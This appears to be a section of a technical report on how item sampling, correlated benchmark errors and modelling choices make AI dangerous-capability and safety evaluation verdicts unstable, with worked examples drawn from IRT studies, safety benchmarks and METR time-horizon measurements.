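A percentage score is hardest to interpret when each model has answered different items. In *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, Kang (2026) claims that simple averaging fails when many results are missing and items differ in difficulty, while IRT recovers the true ranking. In one of Kang's examples, a strong system tested only on hard items and a weak one tested only on easy items both score about 73%, although their abilities are 2.5 logits apart.

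Kang simulated four cases and measured the correlation between the estimated and true rankings, where 1 means the same order. In a case modelled on the language benchmark GLUE, 12 models each took all eight tasks, and averaging their scores ranked them perfectly. In a case about security products, a third of the results were missing, and the correlation for averaging fell to 0.81. Item response theory (IRT) produced the correct ranking in both cases.

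A larger set of simulations varied the share of missing results from 0 to 70% and the gap between the easiest and hardest items from 0.5 to 5 logits. At the extreme, the correlation for averaging was 0.24, while the mean correlation for IRT never fell below 0.993.

The evidence for these claims is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Kang built the security case so that a weak product faced only easy attacks and the best product faced mostly hard ones. Averaging gave the same correlation in all 20 repetitions, so the repetitions add little to a single constructed example. When results went missing at random, the lowest correlation in the larger set, which had only ten systems and ten items, was 0.77 instead of 0.24. With 70% of results missing, each system had taken about three items.

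IRT also had an advantage it would not have with real data, because Kang generated the answers from the two-parameter model and then fitted that same model to them. He describes this as a deliberate, controlled test and does not claim that real evaluations follow the model. Each system also made at least 100 attempts at each item it took, which removed most of the noise between runs.

Randomly drawn forms correspond to the milder case, since chance decides which items each model takes. Kang's warning applies more directly when testers choose items to suit the model, for example by adapting attacks to its defences. Verdicts can be wrong even when the ranking is perfect. If every model takes the same unusually hard form, several may stay below a threshold they should have crossed.

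### Release gates with several benchmarks

Developers seldom rely on a single benchmark, and using several should make a lucky result on one less decisive. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) calculates how much additional tests help when their errors are correlated. In the calculation, each candidate model is either acceptable or unacceptable, and a single test wrongly clears 30% of unacceptable models and wrongly stops 5% of acceptable ones. Error from sampling items is part of these rates.

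Pollanen models the tests' tendency to err together by using a hidden factor that affects a model's results on every test. For an unacceptable model, this factor describes how hard its flaw is for the whole set of tests to detect. The latent correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the hidden scores behind two tests' results, among models of the same kind. When ρ is 0, the tests' errors are independent.

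In the main example, there are 100 unacceptable models for every acceptable one, and a model must pass every test to be released. The aim is for 99% of released models to be acceptable. If the tests are independent, this takes eight tests, and 66% of acceptable models pass them all. If the correlation between tests (ρ) is 0.3, it takes 74 tests, and 30% of acceptable models pass. At a ρ of 0.5, it takes 5,182 tests, and fewer than 10% pass.

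When the errors are independent, not every test has to clear the model. With 20 tests, requiring 15 to clear the model also reaches the 99% target, and it releases almost every acceptable model. When the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.3, even if all 20 tests must clear a model, only 86% of the released models would be acceptable.

The developer also has to know the correlation, ρ. In a second example, a training run produces 500 versions of a model, of which 10 are acceptable, and the developer releases only those that pass all 12 benchmarks. The developer can expect to release 0.4 unacceptable versions if ρ is 0.2, but 4.3 if ρ is 0.4. Requiring versions to pass only 11 of the 12 benchmarks has a smaller effect, raising the expected number from 0.4 to 2.3 when ρ is 0.2.

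These figures are severe mainly because Pollanen's acceptable models are rare. A dangerous-capability evaluation usually concerns one model, which the developer may think is about as likely to be acceptable as not. With those odds, a model cleared by the same 12 benchmarks at a ρ of 0.4 would have a nearly 99% chance of being acceptable, but the benchmarks would still reject 31% of acceptable models.

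If evaluators draw a separate form for each benchmark, it is reasonable to assume that errors from item sampling alone are independent, since an unlucky draw on one benchmark does not make an unlucky draw on another more likely. But problems such as weak prompts or a lenient grader can affect every benchmark at once. Under the four-part LAB-Bench rule, a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 would raise a borderline model's chance of reaching all four human baselines from one in sixteen to one in five.

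Pollanen calculated his tables from chosen values, not from measurements of real release gates. He notes that estimating the error rates and ρ requires a group of models already known to be acceptable or unacceptable. Such a group hardly exists for dangerous capabilities, because real misuse is rare and evaluators cannot observe most of the harm they are trying to prevent.

### How late a test detects a crossing

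Developers test a series of increasingly capable models, so missing a threshold crossing in one model may only delay its detection until a later model. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this delay in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place danger on a single scale and order the tests by the level of danger each can detect. A sensitivity function, *r*(*y*), describes how well the tests cover each level *y*. The evaluator estimates danger as the highest level that any test detects.

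A model whose true level is *y*ₜ cannot trigger a test for a higher level. The chance that the tests detect that it has crossed a threshold *y*\* is

1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ.

If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the chance of detection is 1 − exp(−*kd*), where *d* is the distance past the threshold. With a sensitivity of 2 per unit of danger, this chance is zero at the threshold, 63% half a unit past it and 95% one and a half units past it. Far from the bottom of the scale, the estimate of danger is on average 1/*k*, or half a unit, too low. If no test covers a stretch of the scale just above the threshold, detection is impossible until a model is past that stretch.

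Bova and colleagues attribute poor detection to uncertainty about the course of AI progress, which makes it hard to build the right tests in time, and to competition between developers, which discourages investment in testing. They recommend dividing resources between tests close to current abilities and tests for more severe dangers. The first kind keeps the estimate up to date, and the second limits how long a sudden jump in capability could go unnoticed.

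In this model, no test can overstate an AI system's danger, so the model covers missed capabilities but not needless restrictions. With a fixed percentage cut, by contrast, about half of the systems whose true score is exactly at the cut will score above it on a random test form.

In the worked case, the verdict also lags behind the model's ability. On the 51-item form with no spread of difficulty, ability must be about 0.46 logits past the cut before the model has a 95% chance of crossing. With a difficulty spread of two logits, it must be about 0.75 logits past. The delay in months depends on how fast ability rises on that scale.

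### What the assumptions decide

A simulation's results follow from the item difficulties it assumes and the rule it uses to generate answers. In *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data*, Lee (2026) shows how much reliability can depend on choices that researchers often treat as routine. Across 25 common ways of generating items, reliability ranged from 0.515 to 0.930 on an index from zero to one. For eight 20-item tests that differed only in how Lee drew the difficulties or discriminations, it ranged from 0.781 to 0.835.

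The worked case is sensitive to such choices too. It assumes that difficulties follow a normal distribution, which puts many items close to the cut. If half the items instead have a difficulty of −2 and half a difficulty of 2, the wrong-side rate on 51 items rises from 14% to 22%, even though the mean is still 0 and the spread is still two logits. With normally distributed difficulties, raising every item's discrimination from 1 to 2 lowers the rate to about 9%.

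In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how item difficulty is distributed in real benchmarks. They estimated Rasch difficulties for 25 benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, coding and medicine, and rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1. In ten of the benchmarks, items would have to move by an average of at least 0.1 to be spread evenly over the scale. This does not count against the assumption that difficulties are normally distributed, because the items in a normally distributed bank of 400 would also have to move by an average of slightly more than 0.1.

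A bigger problem for the simulation is that some benchmarks, as Sun and colleagues found, have no items over large stretches of the difficulty scale. They prove that an improvement confined to such a stretch can go undetected however often the model repeats the test. The simulation cannot reproduce this failure, because in the Rasch model a rise in ability increases the chance of success on every item.

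The simulation also generates each answer independently, given the model's ability and the item's difficulty, but real items often overlap. If evaluators draw related items in groups, and the overlap makes a 51-item form only about as informative as 25 independent items, the wrong-side rate in the worked case with a spread of two logits would rise from 14% to about 22%.

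## What models' recorded answers show

An evaluator can estimate item difficulties from many models' recorded answers, rather than assuming them as a simulation does. Several research groups did this in 2026, mostly to find out how few items could stand in for a whole benchmark. They measured how closely a short form reproduced the models' full scores or ranking. Neither measure is a wrong-side rate, but the published figures can be used to estimate one roughly.

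### Random and selected items

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted a two-parameter IRT model to each of six safety benchmarks. Most of them test how a model handles harmful requests, but WMDP-Bio asks multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Its items varied more in discrimination than those of any other benchmark, with a standard deviation 0.97 times the mean. A few items separated the models sharply, but most hardly separated them at all.

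In each trial the researchers set aside ten models, estimated the items' properties from the rest, and used those estimates to select a short form. They then compared the ten models' ranking on the short form with their ranking on the full benchmark, and averaged the results over 70 to 100 random splits. The table compares random forms with an adaptive test, which chooses each item to suit the model's estimated ability. The last two columns give rank correlations. The form length is the shortest tried at which the adaptive test reached a correlation of 0.90, except on SafetyBench, where it never did.

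| Benchmark | Models | Items | Spread of discrimination (relative to mean) | Form length | Random items | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 0.92 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 0.69 | 51 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 0.61 | 17 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 0.93 | over 3,000 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 0.46 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
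| WMDP-Bio | 29 | 1,273 | 0.97 | 78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Selection helped most on very short forms. On WMDP-Bio, its advantage was small at 78 items and almost gone at 234, where the correlations were 0.92 for selected items and 0.91 for random ones. On SafetyBench, random items did clearly better. Poor calibration is a likely reason. Only 29 models had taken SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio, which left 19 for estimating the properties of thousands of items. With so few models, an item can look highly discriminating by chance, and a procedure that selects for high discrimination will pick many such items. Some of the variation in discrimination on WMDP-Bio may be due to chance too.

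A short form with a rank correlation of 0.90 can easily give wrong verdicts. Suppose it ranks ten models correctly except that it swaps first and second place, third and fourth, and so on down the list. The correlation is still 0.94, but if the cutoff lies between two swapped models, the form must give at least one of them the wrong verdict.

Sampling theory can be used to estimate the error in a model's score, which a rank correlation does not measure. With one run per item, a random 78-item form has a standard error of up to 5.7 percentage points. With an error that large, a model whose bank score is five points from the cut would get the wrong verdict about 19% of the time. Forms of that length still ranked the models on WMDP-Bio fairly well because most of the models' scores are far apart.

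Evaluators also can't apply the original cut directly to a short form made of selected items, because favouring items that discriminate well between models changes the form's average difficulty. They first have to convert the short-form result into a predicted score on the full bank.

### From prediction error to wrong verdicts

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues made this conversion for their eight benchmarks of safe behaviour. They collected one answer per item from each model, then removed items that every model answered alike or that had no valid answers, which left 5,067 of 5,255. In each of 20 trials, they calibrated the items on three quarters of the models and tested the short forms on the rest, using a regression to predict full scores from short-form results. They did the same with 100 random forms of the same length, so the comparison isolates the choice of items.

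They built one 25-item form for each of the three traits they found. The table gives the typical error of the predicted scores on a 100-point scale. The wrong-side rates are rough conversions for a model five points from the cut and assume normally distributed errors.

| Trait | Error, selected items | Error, random items | Wrong-side rate, selected | Wrong-side rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
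| Refusal strictness | 4.7 | 6.2 | 14% | 21% |
| Truthfulness | 4.1 | 4.8 | 11% | 15% |
| Contextual harm | 6.5 | 6.7 | 22% | 23% |

Selecting items prevents about a third of the wrong verdicts on refusal strictness but almost none on contextual harm. Adaptive tests of individual benchmarks also had a limited benefit, which shrank as the tests got longer. With ten items, they estimated scores on three benchmarks with 18–34% less error than random items. With 25 items the advantage was 4–21%, and with 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Many dangerous-capability tests already have around 50 items, so choosing items by these methods might not make their verdicts much steadier.

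The error for a new frontier model could be larger than the table suggests. A regression pulls predictions towards the average, so it tends to underestimate unusually high scores. If the score measured a dangerous capability and the cutoff were far above average, too many models would be cleared. The test models were also a random quarter of the same pool as the calibration models, whereas a developer deciding on a release is usually testing a model stronger than any in the calibration group. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that future models will require their own calibration.

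They also checked how stable the item estimates were by splitting the models into two halves, choosing the 25 most discriminating items using one half, and re-estimating them using the other. With an ordinary fit, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on the benchmark AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised these figures to 68% and 76%. The problem was therefore manageable with 192 models, but it would be worse for a developer who calibrates a secret item bank on a dozen.

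Researchers in the same project sent 500 selected items to 16 models again, which gives a measure of how much answers vary between runs. On Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests, the typical model's verdicts differed between runs on 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, where an automatic grader compares answers with reference texts, they differed on 25%. Two runs disagree on an item with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the disagreement rate is twice the within-item variance *W*. For TruthfulQA, *W* is therefore about 0.125, which is at least half the total variance of a single answer because that total cannot exceed 0.25. Repeated runs would make scores on those items considerably more stable, but they would help much less on Do-Not-Answer, where *W* is about 0.014.

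### Refusal and ignorance

Most of these benchmarks measure what a model is willing to do. A model that could explain how to culture a pathogen but refuses to will look safe on HarmBench, even though someone who gets past the refusal can get the explanation. A stable verdict on such a benchmark is therefore about the model's safeguards. The response matrices show the effects of item sampling in real data, but they contain little evidence on dangerous capability.

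WMDP tests knowledge, although its scoring can hide this. Spagliardi and colleagues counted wrong answers as safe, so a high score meant that the model knew little. *BenchMIRT* (2026), a study by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), used similar scoring. It covered 100 open-weight models and 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Ai2 fitted an IRT model that allows several abilities, without specifying which ability each benchmark was meant to measure. Two abilities emerged, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning.

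Scores on WMDP had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning and only 0.21 with safety. The first correlation is negative because models score higher when they refuse or don't know the answer. With the scoring reversed, hazardous knowledge would have a correlation of 0.89 with general reasoning, higher than the 0.81 for GPQA, which Ai2 counts as a reasoning benchmark.

A cutoff score on WMDP therefore separates models largely by general ability. The correlation is less useful for a model in the middle of a generation of similar models, because it leaves about a fifth of the variance in scores unexplained. That is enough to put two models with equal reasoning ability on different sides of the cutoff. The 100 models also ranged widely in strength, which tends to raise a correlation, and all of them dated from March 2025 or earlier. The correlation could be much weaker among the leading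 models of a single year.

Ai2 found that its IRT model predicted 79% of individual answers correctly, compared with 70% for the average score. But the average score was slightly better at predicting how models would rank on randomly chosen items it had not used. The IRT model therefore adds little for an evaluator who wants to know how a model would do on another random form.

### Twelve models on a bank of hazardous knowledge

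Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a capability test in *FUSE*. They gave 12 commercial models 3,773 four-option questions, 1,938 in biology and 1,835 in chemistry, and estimated each model's ability with a Rasch-type model that includes a 25% guessing floor. Refusal, which they tested separately, can differ widely between models with similar knowledge. The abilities of Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3, averaged over the two subjects, differed by 0.01 logits, but their scores on a 100-point scale of resistance to harmful requests differed by about 30 points.

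The table gives abilities in logits, with standard errors in brackets, and the share of correct answers on three sets of items. The 304 hazard-specific items are directly about the dangerous subject matter, and 138 of them are specific enough to help with a harmful act. The other 3,469 items are background science.

| Model | Biology ability | Chemistry ability | All 3,773 items | 304 hazard-specific | 138 most specific |
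|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −2.05 (0.10) | −4.09 (0.16) | 55.6% | 53.6% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −1.22 (0.09) | −1.20 (0.10) | 67.5% | 60.2% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | −1.77 (0.10) | −0.45 (0.10) | 68.1% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.24 (0.11) | 0.02 (0.10) | 76.9% | 72.0% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.29 (0.10) | 0.56 (0.11) | 77.0% | 73.7% | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.77 (0.12) | −0.11 (0.10) | 78.1% | 74.0% | 65.2% |
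| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.37 (0.10) | 1.11 (0.11) | 78.5% | 73.7% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.53 (0.11) | 0.37 (0.10) | 78.6% | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.82 (0.12) | 0.45 (0.10) | 79.6% | 79.3% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.20 (0.13) | 0.82 (0.11) | 82.0% | 78.6% | 73.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.04 (0.12) | 0.83 (0.11) | 82.2% | 75.7% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.59 (0.14) | 1.21 (0.11) | 84.0% | 78.0% | 71.7% |

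Two models differ clearly in ability if the gap between them is at least 1.96 times its standard error. By that test, the biology items do not separate 8 of the 66 pairs of models. These include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.8, as well as Claude Opus 4.5 paired with each of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3. The chemistry items do not separate 10 pairs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Neither set of items separates DeepSeek-V4-Flash from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or GPT-5.4 from Kimi K3.

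More than 1,800 items in each subject, far more than a developer would normally use, do not separate these pairs. On a random 40-item form from the biology bank, the standard error would be about seven times as large, roughly 0.7 logits. All but the three oldest models lie within two logits of one another, so a form of that length could do little more than distinguish the strongest from the weakest. The error is more than twice the 0.32 logits possible with 40 well-matched items and no guessing, partly because many of the bank's items are too easy for recent models.

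The choice of items within the bank makes a larger difference. If the cut were 75% correct, nine of the 12 models would cross it on the full bank, but only four on the hazard-specific items and only DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the 138 most specific ones. Five verdicts would change between the full bank and the hazard-specific items, although Jin and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of scores. Those five models keep roughly the same ranks, but they fall below the cut because the hazard-specific items are harder and all five are within four points of the cut.

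That difference arose because the 304 items were deliberately selected by content, not randomly sampled. A developer worried about weapons has good reason to prefer them to questions on background science. But because the sample is smaller, scores on it have a standard error of about 2.5 points. Claude Opus 4.5, at 74.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 74.7%, could easily have crossed the same threshold on another 304 questions of this kind. Narrowing a bank to its most relevant items makes the score more relevant to danger but less precise.

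Refusals may also have lowered some of the ability estimates, because Jin and colleagues counted an empty reply as a wrong answer. In their separate test of resistance to harmful requests, the three Claude Opus models returned nothing in 68–79% of turns, apparently because a filter removed the reply. Claude Opus 4.8 is more than a logit below Opus 4.5 in biology but more than a logit above it in chemistry. A filter that blocked biology questions could explain part of this pattern, but the published estimates can't confirm it.

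### Fitting a time horizon

Some evaluators use a suite of long practical tasks instead of a bank of questions. METR summarises a model's results on its suite as a time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the method's main authors, stresses that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own, and that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

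The fit is a close relative of IRT. If a person needs time *t* for a task, a model with a time horizon of *h* completes it with probability

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

The logarithm of the time horizon takes the place of ability, and the logarithm of the human time takes the place of difficulty. METR records or estimates the human times, has the model attempt the tasks, and finds the values of *h* and β that best match the successes and failures. Because the difficulties come from human times, METR doesn't need a large group of AI models to calibrate them. But two tasks that take a person the same time may differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. The formula treats them as equally difficult, so the differences it ignores become sampling error.

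β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and it plays the part of discrimination. In METR's original method, however, it belongs to the AI model instead of the item and is the same for every task, as Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, points out.

A low β makes the horizon hard to estimate precisely. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a forum post about the model's first result, includes a statement from METR that the model's horizon for 80% success was only 27 minutes. METR attributed the gap between the two horizons to an unusually flat success curve. They imply a β of about 0.4, so each doubling of task length near the 50% horizon lowers the success rate by about ten percentage points. The expected success rate on eight-hour tasks is 43%. If it were 50%, the horizon would be eight hours instead of nearly five. The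 suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more at the time, so one more success would have raised the success rate on those tasks by seven points. Results on shorter tasks also shape the curve, which limits the effect of any single result.

### Resampling the tasks

METR estimates the error from the choice of tasks with a bootstrap, which uses the existing suite to imitate other suites that METR might have assembled. In its simplest form the procedure has four steps:

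1. Draw a new suite of the same size at random from the existing tasks, putting each task back after drawing it. Some tasks will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit the curve to the model's results on the new suite and record the time horizon.
3. Repeat the first two steps thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the recorded horizons.

METR's version resamples families of related tasks first, then tasks within each family, then the model's attempts at each task. The resulting interval accounts for both overlap between tasks and variation between runs, and it describes generalized accuracy.

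In January 2026 METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, increasing the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The upper end is 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times on the old suite.

Evaluators rarely publish results for one model on two different sets of tasks, but METR did so when it changed its suite. Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite to 5 hours 20 minutes on the new one. If the threshold for dangerous capability had been five hours, the model would have crossed it only on the new suite. METR attributes the changes in horizons mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs, with a small contribution from new testing software. The two suites share many tasks, so results from two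 entirely separate suites would probably differ more.

### An eight-hour cut

If a developer treated a model as dangerous once its horizon reached eight hours (480 minutes), Opus 4.5's estimate of 320 minutes would fall below that threshold. But its interval extends well above eight hours, so the result would be inconclusive. If the true horizon is 320 minutes and estimates from other suites vary as widely as the interval implies, about one suite in six would put the model above the threshold. Two independent suites would give different verdicts about 28% of the time. These figures assume that the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

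An interval of the same relative width would include eight hours for any estimate between about 3.5 and 15 hours. METR reports in its note on limitations that horizons grew about sixfold in nine months. At that rate, the leading models would take about seven months to cross this undecided range, and several releases could fall within it.

The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the intervals are too wide to separate even models that plainly differ. Its example is GPT-4 and the much later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose intervals overlap substantially. The post overstates the problem for ranking, because both models attempted the same tasks, which makes the difference between their horizons more certain than either horizon alone. Shared tasks don't reduce the uncertainty when one model's horizon is compared with a fixed threshold, and the same is true of percentage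 scores.

In a discussion of *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an author of METR's original paper acknowledged that the time horizon metric does not use data very efficiently. METR chose it because it is easy to interpret, and made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. Error bars narrow enough to show a trend over several years can still be too wide to support a verdict on one release.

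### Too few long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Only five of its 228 tasks last 16 hours or more, so it has few longer tasks for a model with a 16-hour horizon. One different result would change the model's success rate on those five by 20 percentage points. If the model solved three of them, the 95% interval for its success rate on such tasks would run from 23% to 88%.

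The bootstrap reveals this instability but cannot correct it. With simple resampling, about one new suite in eight would contain two or fewer draws from the five long tasks, and about one in 160 would contain none. In those cases the fitted curve depends almost entirely on shorter tasks, and METR must extrapolate from them to estimate the horizon. Failures on a few shorter tasks can then change the estimate substantially, because they flatten the curve. Resampling also cannot show how the model would have performed on kinds of long task that the suite lacks.

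METR had already discounted part of an interval for this reason. After Opus 4.5's first result, it said that the suite had too few long tasks to set a firm upper bound. Based on experience with the model and on other benchmarks, it added that it would be surprised if further work showed a horizon of 20 hours or more. The larger suite lowered the upper bound, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even that suite as nearly saturated.

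METR's web page for new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists Time Horizon 1.1 as the current suite. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, and reported only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. That estimate puts the model above an eight-hour threshold, but doesn't show whether it is above or below a 24-hour one.

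The human completion times are another weakness at this end of the scale. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting at least eight hours, and relied on estimates for the rest. If all the times were 25% too long, every horizon would also be 25% too long. Resampling would not reveal the error, because every new suite would use the same wrong times.

Gaps lower on the scale had similar effects in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the old suite between one and four hours long, the range where the best models' horizons fell that year. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon, even unintentionally, by training on the few skills those tasks required.

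### Task sampling and modelling choices

A verdict can also change when METR analyses the same results differently. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with smaller effects on older models. METR also found that results had become more sensitive to modelling choices as the suite approached saturation. With few failures left to fix the curve's position, it depends more on the form of the statistical model.

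The sampling error is still larger than a 20% reduction, which is about a third of a doubling. Opus 4.5's interval extends about 0.9 doublings below the estimate and 1.2 above. The published figures for Opus 4.5 predate the correction. If it lowered them by the full 20%, the estimate would be 256 minutes and the interval 136 to 583, which would leave the eight-hour verdict undecided. According to a third-party summary of METR's analysis on the website 4o4-ai, reasonable alternative models generally gave results within the published intervals, and the author considered the selection of tasks the most important source of uncertainty.

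Near a threshold, the smaller error can still decide the verdict. With a threshold of eight hours, a model whose estimated horizon was nine hours before the correction and 7.2 hours afterwards would have changed from crossed to cleared without attempting any new tasks. A modelling choice also tends to shift the estimated horizons of all recent models in the same direction, so it can reverse several verdicts at once. Adding tasks reduces this problem only if they are long enough to show where the models begin to fail.

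The analysis matters more for an 80% horizon, which depends heavily on the steepness of the curve. A developer might prefer to set a cut there, reasoning that a system is dangerous when it succeeds reliably. Opus 4.5 had a longer 50% horizon than any METR had published before, yet its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, shorter than the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A cut at an 80% horizon of 30 minutes would have cleared Opus 4.5 but not GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

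A commenter on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside re-analysis of METR's results, noted that the public data include only one human time per task. That is too little to show how uncertain the times are, so any estimate that allows for this uncertainty depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions. The commenter thought this was already true of 80% horizons.

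## Test designs that make the verdict more stable

In the worked case from the simulations, a model half a logit above the cut gets the wrong verdict 14% of the time on a random 51-item form. The bank follows the Rasch model, with a difficulty spread of two logits. With the same number of items and one run of each, an evaluator who knows the items' difficulties can lower that rate to 8%, and one who can choose items at the cut can lower it to 4%. These figures, and all calculations below without a named source, are this report's own.

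### More items or more runs

For a wrong-side rate of 5%, the bank score has to be 1.645 standard errors from the cut. Rearranging the formula for the standard error gives the number of items this takes:

*n* = (1.645/*d*)² × (*B* + *W*/*r*),

where *d* is the distance from the cut as a proportion, *B* and *W* are the variances between and within items, and *r* is the number of runs per item. The table assumes a cut near 50%, where *B* + *W* is about 0.25.

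| Distance from the cut | Items, 1 run each | Items, 10 runs each, *B* three quarters of the variance | Items, 10 runs each, *B* one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 68 | 52 | 22 |
| 5 points | 270 | 210 | 88 |
| 2 points | 1,700 | 1,300 | 550 |
| 1 point | 6,800 | 5,200 | 2,200 |

Lowering the wrong-side rate from 5% to 1% doubles the number of items needed. The evaluator does not know the model's distance *d* from the cut before the test, but can decide in advance the smallest distance that matters and accept a higher error rate for models closer than that.

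Running 210 items ten times each takes 2,100 attempts, compared with 270 if each item is new. Repeats are therefore a poor use of computing time while the bank still has unused items, but they make sense when items are expensive to write. If a new item costs *k* times as much as a run, the cheapest design runs each item about √(*kW*/*B*) times, where *W* is the variance within items and *B* the variance between them. A laboratory task that costs as much to write as 100 runs would be run about six times if a quarter of the variance is within items, and about 17 times if three quarters is.

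In a 2024 example protocol for testing whether AI systems can act autonomously, METR relied on repeated runs of each task. The evaluator first runs each task once. If the 95% interval includes the threshold, the evaluator either reruns all the tasks until the interval falls below the threshold, correcting for early stopping, or treats the model as above it. METR had seen large differences between runs of the same agent on the same task, but repeats reduce only the error from that variation. With enough repeats, an interval that counts only variation between runs will exclude the threshold for almost any model, even if a different set of tasks would have put the model on the other side.

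### Forms balanced by difficulty

With stratification, an evaluator divides the bank into bands of difficulty and draws a set number of items from each, so that no form is unusually hard or easy. On random forms in the worked case, the model averages 29.3 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and needs 26 to cross the threshold. Drawing one item from each of 51 narrow bands removes nearly all the variance between items and lowers the standard deviation to 2.75. The boundary of 25.5 is then 1.39 standard deviations below the average instead of 1.09, and the wrong-side rate falls from 14% to 8%. With five wide bands, the rate would be 9%.

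*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tested the idea on an AI agent that answers questions about data. The study used 574 runs of the agent's 519-question benchmark, recorded over 52 days. It estimated question difficulties from the first half of the runs, picked the middle question from each difficulty band, and compared scores on this short form with scores on the full benchmark in the second half. The table gives the average error in percentage points. The last column is for an adaptive test, which chooses each question based on earlier answers.

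| Questions | Random | Stratified | Adaptive, one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.37 | 6.46 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 2.92 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.43 | 1.37 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.79 |

Fifty stratified questions gave a smaller error than 75 random ones. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a version of the agent whose score on the full benchmark is five points from the threshold would get the wrong verdict about 12% of the time on 50 stratified questions and 18% on 50 random ones. She and Lin did not test decisions at a threshold, which they list as a gap. More elaborate methods, which grouped questions by their patterns of past answers, did worse than random sampling on tests of 200 questions or more.

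Stratification needs estimates of how hard each question is for language models, and question writers' labels can be a poor guide. A rough ordering may be enough, however. Estimates from a single day's 14 runs gave nearly the same error on 200 questions as estimates from four weeks of runs (1.41 and 1.40 points, using a statistical model to fill in the unasked questions). The same form also worked on five other families of agents without recalibration, with an error of 1.47 points compared with 1.86 for random questions. All of these agents did the same kind of work, so the result may not hold for a frontier model much stronger than any the evaluator has tested.

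Evaluators can also base the score on task difficulty. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025), by the AI security company Irregular, recommends calculating a success rate for each difficulty level and plotting the rates as a curve. The model's capability is the level at which the curve falls to a preset rate, such as 10%. Adding easy tasks to the test doesn't change this level, though it would raise the overall percentage of tasks solved.

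The weakness of this method is that it estimates each rate from only part of the test. Suppose a level has ten tasks, each run once, so that a single success reaches the 10% mark. A model with a true success rate of 5% at that level would reach the mark 40% of the time, and one with a true rate of 20% would miss it 11% of the time.

METR's 2024 protocol has a similar weakness. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, and each level covers durations four times as long as the one before. The model's average success rates at each level add up to *L*, and its time horizon is 4 to the power *L* in minutes. A model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels, and on none above, has an *L* of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. The levels have equal weight, so METR can add tasks without changing the expected score. But if a level has only five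 tasks, one more success there raises *L* by 0.2 and the horizon by 32%.

### Equating forms

Equating adjusts the cut to the difficulty of each form. The usual method puts some shared items, called anchors, in both forms. If one group of models takes form A and another takes form B, their results on the anchors show how much the groups differ in ability. The rest of the difference in their scores is due to the difficulty of the forms. The evaluator can then place both forms on one ability scale, set the cut there, and work out what score a model at the cut would get on each form.

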